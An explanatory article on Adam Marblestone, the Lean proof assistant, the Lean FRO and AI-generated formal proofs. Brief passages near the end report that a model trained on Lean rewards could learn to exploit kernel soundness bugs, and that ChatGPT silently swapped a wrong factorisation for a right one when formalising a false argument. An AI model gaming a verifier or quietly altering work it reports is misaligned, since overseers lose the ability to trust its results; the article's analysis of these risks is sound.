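# Adam Marblestone on Lean, AI for mathematics and formal verification

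## What is Lean, and who is Adam Marblestone?

Adam Marblestone is a scientist and the co-founder of Convergent Research, a nonprofit that builds tools for other scientists. He argues that proofs a machine can check give AI a reliable signal to learn from, since a computer can mark every attempt right or wrong. He also argues that such proofs give people a reason to trust a result without trusting its author. His argument centres on Lean, an open-source programming language and proof assistant in which people or AI write proofs that a computer checks step by step.

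Marblestone made both halves of the argument in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He called proving theorems in Lean a "perfect RLVR task". RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains AI by rewarding answers that an automatic check finds correct. On trust, he imagined an amateur who wants to add to a proof by Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians. Tao has no reason to believe a stranger, but Marblestone said that "if Lean says it's correct, it's just correct."

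Marblestone studied theoretical physics at Yale and did his doctorate in biophysics at Harvard, according to Convergent Research's profile, *Adam Marblestone*. He later worked as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team. In 2021 he co-founded Convergent, which starts focused research organizations (FROs), time-limited nonprofits that are run like start-ups and each build a tool or dataset for a whole field. One of these, the Lean FRO, has developed Lean since July 2023. In late 2025 it listed Marblestone as one of its three directors, with Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura and Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, so he speaks about Lean as one of the people responsible for it.

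On 2 November 2026, Convergent Research announced that he would step down as chief executive on 1 December and move to a "strategic advisory role", which he now holds. He made his main public statements about Lean while he was running the organisation. Most of his writing on AI safety is about the brain's reward functions (the inborn signals that steer what a brain learns) rather than Lean.

### A small theorem in Lean

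According to the Lean FRO, de Moura created Lean in 2013 and released version 0.1 in June 2014. The current generation, Lean 4, dates from September 2023.

Mathematicians write most proofs in prose for readers who know the field. They skip steps that those readers can fill in and rely on referees to notice if a skipped step is false. In Lean, a person or a program has to supply every step, down to the rules of arithmetic.

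Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even, which the official textbook works through in *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4. With one step to a line, the definition, the theorem and the proof look like this:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n) := by
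  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  exists j + k
  rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line defines a number n as even if there exists some k with n = 2 · k. `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards, `Prop` marks the definition as a statement that can be true or false, and `∃` means "there exists". The theorem takes two numbers, m and n, and two assumptions, labelled `hm` (m is even) and `hn` (n is even). The conclusion, that m + n is even, comes just before `:= by`.

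The four indented lines are the proof. Each is a tactic, a command that builds part of a proof. As someone writes, the editor shows the available facts and the goal still to be proved, and each tactic changes that display.

| Tactic | Facts available afterwards | Goal still open |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | m is even; n is even | m + n is even |
| `obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm` | m = 2 · j; n is even | m + n is even |
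| `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn` | m = 2 · j; n = 2 · k | m + n is even |
| `exists j + k` | the same | m + n = 2 · (j + k) |
| `rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]` | the same | none |

The first two tactics use the assumptions that m and n are even to give numbers j and k with m = 2 · j and n = 2 · k. The third supplies j + k as the number whose double is m + n. The tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", then proves the remaining equation. It replaces m with 2 · j and n with 2 · k, and multiplies out the bracket on the right using `Nat.mul_add`, a theorem in Lean's library. Both sides are now 2 · j + 2 · k, which completes the proof.

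Some tactics do far more than this. `grind`, which the Lean FRO shipped in August 2025, can finish whole arguments by itself. In an example on Lean's home page, x and y are integers, 11x + 13y is between 27 and 45, and 7x − 9y is at least −10. These conditions imply that 7x − 9y is greater than 4, which isn't obvious, but the entire proof in Lean is the word `grind`.

### What the kernel checks

The kernel is the small core program in Lean that accepts or rejects each finished proof. Tactics assemble an object called a proof term, and the kernel checks that object rather than the tactics themselves.

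Everything in Lean has a type, as values do in many programming languages. The number 7, for example, has type `Nat`. A statement such as "m + n is even" is also a type, and the objects of that type are proofs of the statement. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the claimed type, a mechanical task that compilers for ordinary languages also do.

For the theorem above, the proof term is essentially a function. It takes m, n and proofs that each is even, and returns a pair consisting of the number j + k and a proof that m + n equals twice that number. The kernel checks that the definition of `IsEven` requires such a pair, and that every rule the term uses yields the conclusion drawn from it. The term refers to earlier results like `Nat.mul_add` by name instead of copying out their proofs. According to *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, a set of university course notes,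 this makes very large libraries feasible.

Now suppose the author mistakenly proposes j · k instead of j + k. The open goal becomes m + n = 2 · (j · k). The first two substitutions turn this into 2 · j + 2 · k = 2 · (j · k), which has no bracketed sum to multiply out, so `rw` fails. Lean marks the line with an error and displays the unproved equation. Here the mistake shows up when the tactic runs, before the kernel has a proof term to check. If a faulty tactic did produce a bad proof term, the kernel would reject it.

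This is why it doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof. De Moura (2026) told a Stanford symposium, in slides titled *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, "You don't need to trust me or my automation." Whether a proof comes from a person, a buggy tactic or a language model that guessed a thousand times before something worked, the kernel checks its proof term by the same rules. The kernel is also small enough to rewrite from scratch. Lean now ships with four checkers besides the official one, so checking a proof with more than one can reveal a mistake in a kernel.

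The kernel checks only the formal statement. As the Lean Language Reference explains in *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant. If the definition above had `3 * k` instead of `2 * k`, the same four tactics would still succeed, and Lean would accept a theorem named `even_add_even` that is about multiples of three. Marblestone's "it's just correct" holds for the formal statement, but somebody still has to read the definitions to check that they match what was meant.

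### "Sorry" and axioms

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal, so people can write a long proof out of order. An author can sketch an argument in ten steps, put `sorry` under each, confirm that the steps together give the theorem, and then fill the gaps one at a time. Closing a goal with `sorry` is not evidence that the goal is true. In *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), a beginner's introduction to Lean by the programmer Dan Abramov, `sorry` closes the goal 2 = 3 as readily as 2 = 2. Lean attaches a warning to any theorem whose own proof contains the word.

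However, the warning doesn't appear on other theorems that depend on the unfinished one. Suppose theorem B has a complete proof that relies on theorem A, and A's proof is a `sorry`. The editor will still show the usual two blue ticks beside B. A reader can find the gap by typing `#print axioms B`, which lists every axiom B depends on, directly or through other theorems. Lean treats each `sorry` as a use of a special axiom called `sorryAx`, so `sorryAx` will appear in the list.

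An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Three of them are standard, and a great deal of ordinary mathematics in Lean uses them:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Classical.choice`: given that a type has at least one member, one may pick a member.
- `Quot.sound`: when one groups objects by some relation, related objects become equal in the grouped version.

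Lean's reference chapter *Axioms* describes these three as known to be consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction. But any user can declare more, and Lean cannot check whether a new one is safe. Abramov gets Lean to accept that 2 + 2 = 6 by declaring an axiom that 2 = 3 and rewriting each 2 in the equation as a 3. The kernel is working correctly, because the conclusion follows from the axiom. The same axiom can be used to prove anything, since a contradiction implies every statement. A careful reader of someone else's proof therefore runs `#print axioms` and looks for any name outside the standard three.

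That check is enough between honest colleagues, but not against an author who sets out to deceive, for instance by redefining a symbol so that a theorem looks like a different one. The reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends a stricter tool, comparator, for both.

### Mathlib

Most of the mathematics in a Lean proof comes from Mathlib, a community-built library of mathematics written in Lean, which volunteers began in 2017. On 1 May 2026, de Moura said it had more than 270,000 theorems in over 2.2 million lines, from more than 750 contributors. By July, *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* listed 283,000 theorems.

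An author who needs a known result imports it and cites it by name, as the small proof above cites `Nat.mul_add`. The kernel has already checked the result, so a newcomer can build on a stranger's work without repeating it or taking it on faith. Proofs are also easier to maintain. When somebody changes a definition, Lean rechecks whatever depends on it and identifies the proofs that no longer work, so people need to fix only those.

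De Moura estimates that Mathlib needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to fully cover modern research mathematics. A definition only makes it possible to state a theorem, and someone must still write the proof. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in a language such as Lean is called formalisation, or autoformalisation when AI does it.

### Programs as well as theorems

Lean is a full programming language. The same file can hold a program and a proof about what that program does.

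De Moura's slides include a short program, `sum`, that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n, followed by a theorem that twice its output equals n · (n + 1) for every n. The proof is by induction. For n = 0, both sides are 0. Suppose the formula holds for n. The program's output for n + 1 is its output for n plus n + 1, so twice the new output is n · (n + 1) + 2 · (n + 1), which equals (n + 1) · (n + 2), as the formula requires. The theorem covers every possible input, whereas testing `sum` on a million inputs would check only those million. In de Moura's demonstration, the file initially had a `sorry` in place of the proof, and the coding agent Claude Code found a proof to replace it.

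Lean can also build the guarantee into the program itself. The manual's chapter on axioms has an example called `nextOdd`, which takes a number k and returns k if it is odd and k + 1 otherwise. An ordinary programming language would give the output's type as "a number", while the Lean type is, in effect, "an odd number equal to k or k + 1". Only one number fits that description for any given k, so the type determines the answer, and Lean will not accept the program without a proof that its output fits. The compiler generates no code for the proof, so the guarantee adds no work when the program runs.

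Industry already uses Lean for larger programs. Amazon Web Services maintains Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may access what in a computer system. Emina Torlak, a scientist there, explains on Lean's home page that the Cedar team proves properties of the core components in Lean and continuously tests the production code, written in the programming language Rust, against the Lean version. The proofs apply to the Lean version, and the tests check that the code customers use behaves the same way.

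A formal specification states what a program must or must not do, and formal verification is proving that the program meets it. Lean's kernel checks such a proof the same way it checks one about even numbers. On this basis, Marblestone told Patel that an AI that can prove the hardest theorems in Lean will also be able to prove "insanely complex things about very complex software".

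## Why did Convergent Research set up an organisation for Lean?

When Convergent Research first approached Lean's developers in autumn 2021, Lean was eight years old and mathematicians had built a large library on it, but very few people were developing Lean itself. For several years after 2015, only de Moura and one student, Sebastian Ullrich, wrote code for it, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, an account of the project by one of its funders. Convergent looks for work that neither universities nor investors are likely to pay for, and it concluded that a full engineering team for Lean qualified.

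### Between the university and the start-up

When Marblestone and his co-founder, Anastasia Gamick, chose Convergent's first FROs, they wanted projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025, *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*). Each project also had to produce a resource that other researchers could use. Marblestone and Gamick think most science doesn't need an FRO.

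Marblestone explained to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2023), in the May 2023 episode *Science is learning from start-ups*, why some projects fit poorly in both university labs and companies. In a university lab, each doctoral student needs a separate thesis and each postdoctoral researcher wants to be first author of a separate paper. That suits the search for new ideas, but not a project whose parts all have to work together. A company can hire the right team, but its investors want a return, which makes it harder to give the product away. One of Convergent's first FROs, Cultivarium, works out recipes for growing and engineering microbes that biologists can't yet use. A company might make money from one such microbe, but Convergent wanted every scientist to have the recipes.

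Lean had similar needs. *The Lean Focused Research Organization*, a 2023 slide deck by Ullrich, lists short-term goals such as fixing error messages that appeared in confusing places. This work helps everyone who uses Lean, but it would be unlikely to earn anyone a doctorate, and a company that paid for it would also be helping its competitors. Microsoft did employ de Moura throughout Lean's first decade, but as a researcher, and by the 2020s Lean's users wanted a finished product.

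Marblestone also told Greenberg that FROs close after a few years because endowing a permanent institute would multiply the cost to donors, and its staff might start to care more about tenure and the next grant than about the tool. For open-source software, he suggested that a much smaller foundation could take over once the expensive engineering was done.

### Why mathematics?

Marblestone and Gamick's team compare technology to the "tech tree" in strategy games, where each invention makes others possible. Medicines and consumer devices are at the tips of the branches. A few basic capabilities near the trunk support many branches, so a missing tool there can hold back much later work. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that science lacks perhaps 100 to 200 capabilities that an FRO would be suited to build, and they want to start with those closest to the trunk.

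Convergent Research had "a hunch" that better infrastructure for mathematics would have high leverage, because so much science rests on mathematics. It chose Lean as a way for mathematicians to trust one another's proofs. By its account, Lean's importance for AI emerged later, and secure software may be another application.

One weakness of the hunch is that biologists and engineers mostly use mathematics that nobody doubts, so better proof-checking won't necessarily speed up their work. Lean's uses in AI and software are better evidence that it is near the trunk. The authors say these uses were not the original reason for choosing Lean, but they became part of the case before the FRO opened. In the May 2023 interview, Marblestone said that Lean's proof checks could be used to train AI systems and that the results might include "super secure software".

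Convergent learned that mathematics lacked tools by asking scientists in many fields what was holding them back. Marblestone had found this gap harder to see than those in his own fields, neuroscience and biology. He had thought mathematicians just needed whiteboards. "I did not realize that math proving infrastructure was a thing," he told Patel.

### From Microsoft to a nonprofit

De Moura had been at Microsoft Research for seven years when he started Lean, according to Convergent Research's *Leonardo de Moura*. He originally aimed to prove software correct, according to Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, an article on Kevin Hartnett's history of Lean. Mathematicians put Lean to a different use. In 2015 Jeremy Avigad's department at Carnegie Mellon taught the first university course that used Lean, and Ullrich came to work with Avigad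 as a visiting master's student. Volunteers began Mathlib in 2017. In 2021 Lean users checked a difficult new proof for Peter Scholze, one of the most accomplished living mathematicians, and *Nature* covered the result.

That autumn the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon $20 million for a centre on Lean led by Avigad. A week later, the Simons Foundation reports, Convergent asked de Moura and Ullrich if they wanted to turn Lean into a new kind of nonprofit. So others also saw Lean's promise, and a university could attract as much money for it as an FRO would need. But Convergent offered a team whose whole job would be to develop the software.

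The launch took almost two more years. In May 2023, Marblestone told Greenberg only that Convergent was "thinking to some extent" about whether an FRO or another engineering project could advance automated theorem proving. De Moura and Ullrich founded the Lean FRO that July. In the same year, Ullrich defended a doctoral thesis on Lean 4, and de Moura left Microsoft for Amazon Web Services (AWS).

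Amazon is still de Moura's main employer, and Convergent says he works as the FRO's chief architect "in his spare time". By October 2026 he had become a vice president and distinguished scientist at AWS, according to the podcaster Ben Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*. Ullrich is the FRO's head of engineering. On 29 October, Ullrich (2026) announced that he had also joined &Truth, a start-up that works on verifying programs, as its "Chief Lean Officer". Both founders now hold posts at companies with a stake in Lean.

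### What the team has built

The FRO hired eleven people in its first year. They closed 406 reported issues and merged 1,545 code changes that year, according to its annual review. They also wrote `omega`, a tactic that proves statements about linear arithmetic with whole numbers, opened Reservoir, a site where users can find one another's Lean packages, and built Verso, a tool for writing documentation. The `grind` tactic and a new compiler followed in August 2025.

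The review acknowledged that the reference manual was unfinished and that the team had been slow to help new users. It also reported that Mathlib had run into several performance problems, and that the team's own improvements to Lean had caused some of the technical trouble.

Some later work has also been delayed. The Lean FRO's roadmap for August 2025 to July 2026 included an automatic code formatter and stack allocation, a compiler change that lets programs use memory more efficiently. The roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 still lists both as future work, and schedules the start of the compiler work for early 2027.

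The new roadmap covers six months instead of a year because, the team writes, the field is "changing too quickly" for annual plans. AI is the main reason. Much of the use of `grind` now comes from AI-generated proofs, so the developers want its error messages to work as well for AI agents as for people. They have decided not to build a debugger, since agents are already good at finding and fixing bugs. After dealing with a kernel bug in summer 2026, they also plan to add a single command that rechecks a project with every kernel that ships with Lean.

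The FRO now runs three AI projects. In Tau Ceti, mathematicians choose what to formalise, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers decide whether each contribution is good enough to include. In Hex, the staff write specifications for algebra software, and agents write the programs and prove them correct. Palomar is a public registry of results that Lean has checked, with the exact statement of each.

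Lean has many more users than it did before the FRO. The figures below come from the history in the Lean FRO's *About* page.

| Measure | Before July 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Stars on GitHub (users' bookmarks) | 1,000 in September 2021 | 5,000 in February 2025; 7,500 in March 2026 |
| Members of the community chat | 5,000 in November 2021 | 10,000 in September 2024 |
| Installs of the main editing software | no figure | over 30,000 during 2024; over 100,000 in total by September 2025 |
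| University courses taught with Lean | first course in January 2015 | over 50 by May 2025 |

In the FRO's first year, monthly active users rose by 49%. More recently, much of the growth has come from AI companies. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Because the FRO's lifetime coincides with the AI boom, these numbers can't show how much of the growth it caused.

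### Who deserves the credit?

In a table of what each FRO has achieved, Marblestone and colleagues make a bold claim for the Lean FRO. They write that it "helped" Google DeepMind's AI win a silver medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and "enabled" Aristotle, a system built by the start-up Harmonic, to reach gold-medal level in 2025. Both companies relied on Lean to check proofs, which shows how much Lean mattered, but Lean is much older than the FRO.

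DeepMind's silver-medal result came in July 2024, when the FRO was a year old. In a statement on the Lean FRO's home page, DeepMind says Lean's "extensibility and verification capabilities" were key to AlphaProof, its system for formal proofs. Lean had both before the FRO existed. AlphaProof also drew on Mathlib, which volunteers finished moving to Lean 4 in the month the FRO opened. Mathematicians had also extended Lean itself, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, puts their extensions at more than 50,000 lines. DeepMind trained AlphaProof, and the FRO may have helped by fixing bugs and making Lean faster, but Marblestone and his co-authors name no particular contribution.

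The case for Harmonic is somewhat better. The FRO's review of its first year lists "support for Harmonic" among its work with AI companies. Harmonic gave the FRO $300,000 in early 2026 and wrote in its announcement, *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*, that Aristotle relies on Lean to verify its answers. But the FRO released `grind`, its best-known automation, a month after the 2025 Olympiad. It is reasonable to say that Lean enabled Aristotle's result, but safer to say only that the FRO supported it.

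There is also evidence that Lean was taking off anyway. Hartnett thinks it had reached "escape velocity" by late 2023, only months after the FRO opened. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that, as the community then grew, people expected a better product, and that "without this money, it would be impossible to run". He is not a neutral witness, but a project with so few core developers would have struggled to serve tens of thousands of new users and several AI companies. The FRO's main contribution was probably to keep Lean usable while demand surged. Marblestone came closer to this view when he told Patel that Lean had developed for years "at Microsoft and other places", and that the FRO's purpose was to bring it more engineering and focus.

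### Money and the plan for 2028

Simons Foundation International gave $5 million towards the launch. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the philanthropist Richard Merkin were also early funders. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. Half went to the FRO and half to a separate Mathlib Initiative, so the library now has its own funding.

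Even so, the Stanford researcher Brando Miranda wrote in *Asking the Right Question* (April 2026) that the Lean FRO was "fighting to stay funded". Miranda gave no figures and was urging readers to support it. Three months later Amazon promised long-term funding, which it described as the largest single donation in the FRO's history, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. Amazon did not name a sum, but it must be more than the $5 million that Simons and Gerko each gave. These gifts and Harmonic's total at least $15 million, before counting the other donors. XTX Markets announced further support in September 2026. The immediate shortage has probably eased.

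Amazon's gift also makes the FRO more dependent on one company. Amazon, its largest donor, now employs its chief architect, de Moura, who sits on the FRO's board. Byron Cook, who founded the AWS group where de Moura works, gave Computer Weekly two reasons for keeping Lean outside Amazon: customers and auditors can inspect the tools for themselves, and every outside contributor makes Lean more useful to AWS. Both are good reasons for Amazon to leave Lean independent, but weaker reasons for it to fund teaching materials or areas of pure mathematics with no commercial use.

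The FRO's five years end in mid-2028, when it plans to disband and hand Lean to a nonprofit foundation like those that support the programming language Rust and the operating system Linux. When Marblestone described such a handover in 2023, he assumed that most of the costly engineering would be finished first. That looks doubtful for Lean, because major compiler work is not due to start until 2027 and demand from AI agents is still growing. A small foundation would have to cut back the planned work or persuade the companies that rely on Lean to keep paying for it.

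## Can AI and a proof checker transform mathematics?

In his May 2023 interview with Greenberg, Marblestone sorted the skills scientists use into three types, according to what an AI could learn them from.

| Type of skill | What an AI can learn from | Marblestone's example |
|---|---|---|
| I | a built-in measure of success | playing Go |
| II | plenty of human examples | writing scientific papers |
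| III | neither | finding a quantum theory of gravity |

An AI can become better than any human at a Type I skill because it can practise against the measure of success indefinitely. It learns a Type II skill by imitating people, and Marblestone suggested that examples from 50 or 100 skilled people might be enough. Nobody has yet found a quantum theory of gravity, so an AI has no successful example to imitate, but he thought many of the smaller tasks involved might be Type II.

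Marblestone said that Lean's checks bring writing proofs closer to Type I, and that a growing library of Lean proofs gives an AI more examples to imitate. In 2023 he was unsure whether language models would be good enough at suggesting the next step. By December 2025 he was confident, and told Patel that training AI on proofs in this way "is going to work".

### How an AI learns from Lean

The training that Marblestone called a "perfect RLVR task" is a loop:

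1. The developers give the model a theorem in Lean without its proof.
2. The model writes one or more attempted proofs.
3. Lean runs each attempt, and the kernel accepts or rejects the result.
4. An accepted proof earns a reward, say 1, and a failed attempt earns 0.
5. The training program adjusts the model so that the choices it made in successful attempts become more likely.

The model then moves on to other theorems, and the proofs it has found can join its training examples.

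Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a theorem and two succeed. The training update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever those two did differently, and next time perhaps ten will succeed. If all 64 fail, they all score 0, so the update can't favour the ones that came closest. The developers therefore need a large supply of theorems that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes prove.

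Greenberg pointed out that the number of possible next steps had long limited automated provers. Suppose a proof has ten steps, with 30 possible tactics at each. There are then about 590 trillion sequences to try, but a model that narrows the choice to three tactics per step leaves 59,049. Marblestone replied that the model only has to shrink the search, not reason perfectly, because Lean rejects the bad guesses.

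His main example was AlphaProof, which he compared to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go. AlphaProof's Olympiad silver medal showed that the method could solve very hard school problems. However, Olympiad contestants know that each problem has a solution they could find within hours, while research mathematicians have no such assurance and also have to choose their problems.

### Could an AI learn which theorems matter?

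Marblestone did not think that the training loop would "solve" mathematics. He told Patel that it leaves out proposing interesting theorems, organising ideas and choosing the broad strategy of a proof. An AI with all the abilities of a human could do these things, but he did not expect proof training alone to produce one.

He suggested how a reward for interesting theorems might work. A good theorem, he said, compresses mathematics because it is short and makes the proofs of many other theorems short too. An example with invented numbers is a library of 100 theorems whose proofs take 50 lines each, and two theorems that an AI could add to it.

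| Added to the library | Lines in its own proof | Lines in the other 100 proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Theorem A, which cuts each of the other proofs to 10 lines | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Theorem B, which no other proof can use | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |

A reward for correctness alone would give A and B 1 each. A reward for compression would favour A, which saves 3,800 lines, over B, which adds 2,000. Marblestone believed some researchers were working on such a reward, and he mentioned a theoretical paper by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on whether there could be a training objective for good conjectures.

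One difficulty is that the score depends on what is already in the library, so a theorem that opens a new field has few proofs to shorten at first. A famous problem can also be valuable mainly for the methods that people invent while trying to solve it. Tao (2026) made this kind of point in a post on 3 September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether speeds in a smooth flow can become infinite. Tao wrote that the answer would not radically change weather forecasting, because engineers and scientists already know how well their simulations work. He had hoped that AI would help to solve the problem in a way that prepared the next advances, and he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it as a source of new ideas. The theorem alone might well score like Theorem B, even though the problem had occupied mathematicians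 for decades.

### How AI found the proofs of 2026

Five days after Tao's post, OpenAI published a proof that such a breakdown can happen, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It released a written proof and a Lean version. According to the company's timeline, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in a post with the same title, OpenAI's agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it in Lean took another 17.

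Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. He had made the proof with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Marblestone had raised the hypothesis in the Patel interview less than a year earlier. Asked in effect how far proof training would go, he wondered aloud whether it would produce a "mechanical proof" of the hypothesis and answered, "Maybe, I don't know."

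Alpöge started from a known argument for a simpler version of the problem and looked for a way to carry it over to whole numbers. Claude supplied much of the technical work, and they also formalised the result. The proof looks like the mechanical kind Marblestone had in mind, but they did not find it by searching through Lean tactics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the news coverage, describes months of work with an expert guiding the model. Alpöge released only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

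An earlier result by Claude related to the same hypothesis also began outside Lean. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote up its findings as a paper, and two of the company's mathematicians examined them while Claude and another employee produced the Lean version.

In all three cases, Lean mainly checked an argument that people or AI had developed in ordinary mathematical terms. Marblestone had described something closer to AlphaGo, in which the AI searches for a formal proof and learns from the checker. Training on Lean proofs may still have helped these models become good at mathematics, but the published accounts of the discoveries are much weaker evidence for that than for Lean's usefulness in checking proofs.

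The informal route became practical partly because translating proofs into Lean now takes far less time and human effort. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. In September 2025 the start-up Math Inc. still needed people to step in when its AI system got stuck formalising the prime number theorem. A year later Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. With translation this fast, an AI can reason in whatever form works best and leave the formal proof until the end.

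### Is a proof correct if Lean accepts it?

The AI-written papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 severely tested Marblestone's claim that "it's just correct". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, used the release to explain on Xena that, before trusting AI-written Lean code, readers should check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

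It can be hard to make a formal statement match the intended theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's `ℕ` includes zero. Setting a, b and c to 0 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it. An expert would spot this mistake quickly, but mistakes would be harder to spot in the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised with AI. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

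OpenAI's Lean code leaves out the main result in about 38 of the 290 papers that Buzzard counts as having code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture. On the other hand, the three papers withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean code, and Lean catches that kind of mistake.

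Even compiling the code can require a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He succeeded after the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can also be wrong. The bug that Lean's developers dealt with in summer 2026 was a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a kernel accept a false statement as proved. Such bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs. An attempt that exploits a bug earns the same reward during training as a real proof, so a model could learn to look for bugs. A human who makes an honest mistake is much less likely to trigger one.

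The Riemann proof shows how well these checks can work when people take the trouble to do them. The day after Alpöge released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it passed all four of Buzzard's tests. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They used an exported copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not run.

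Two of those checkers, `con-leche` and `con-ron`, come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Hales gives a related reason for confidence in Lean's foundation, type theory. In 1997 the computer scientist Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between set theory with some further standard axioms and a close relative of Lean's type theory. A contradiction in one would therefore lead to a contradiction in the other.

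In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knew a theorem was true until he had studied the proof and convinced himself. But anyone with a big enough computer can repeat Lean's check, which is unusual for an appeal to authority. Most mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read, and they can rarely test those as thoroughly.

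Human review looked weaker the same day. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and another mathematician had been reading for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. Masullo's readers had to look for mistakes one by one, whereas the Lean community could test Alpöge's whole proof within a day.

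### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A paper can be wrong even if the Lean proof that comes with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false argument for the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, ChatGPT used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

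Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different method. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, but they say the written argument still needs ordinary peer review. They also argue that no program could translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general.

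This is a problem for anyone who wants to use Lean to train an AI that reasons in prose. If the AI's translator quietly repairs bad arguments, the AI will be rewarded for wrong reasoning. Marblestone's original loop avoids this because the model writes the Lean proof directly.

### What mathematicians gain and lose

Marblestone compared mathematics without AI and Lean to programming in the days when everyone wrote assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. Few people could do it, progress was slow and lonely, and a project built on a good idea could fail because of a slip in the code. He expected AI and Lean to take over the equivalent chores in mathematics, such as checking small intermediate results.

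This part of his forecast has held up well. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers in Lean, and gives instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading model. Buzzard, who introduced Taylor's post, wrote that he probably wouldn't have believed this in 2024.

Marblestone also hoped that people outside a field could contribute more if a computer did the mathematics for them. He imagined "outsider string theorists", and even an outsider who finds the quantum theory of gravity. The Riemann proof supports a more modest version of this, since AI let an expert go well beyond his own specialty and Lean gave others a reason to believe the result. Alpöge is a professional mathematician who had hoped since his student days to work on the problem, but the proof relies on areas he had not mastered, and he could not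 have judged every part of it himself when he released it.

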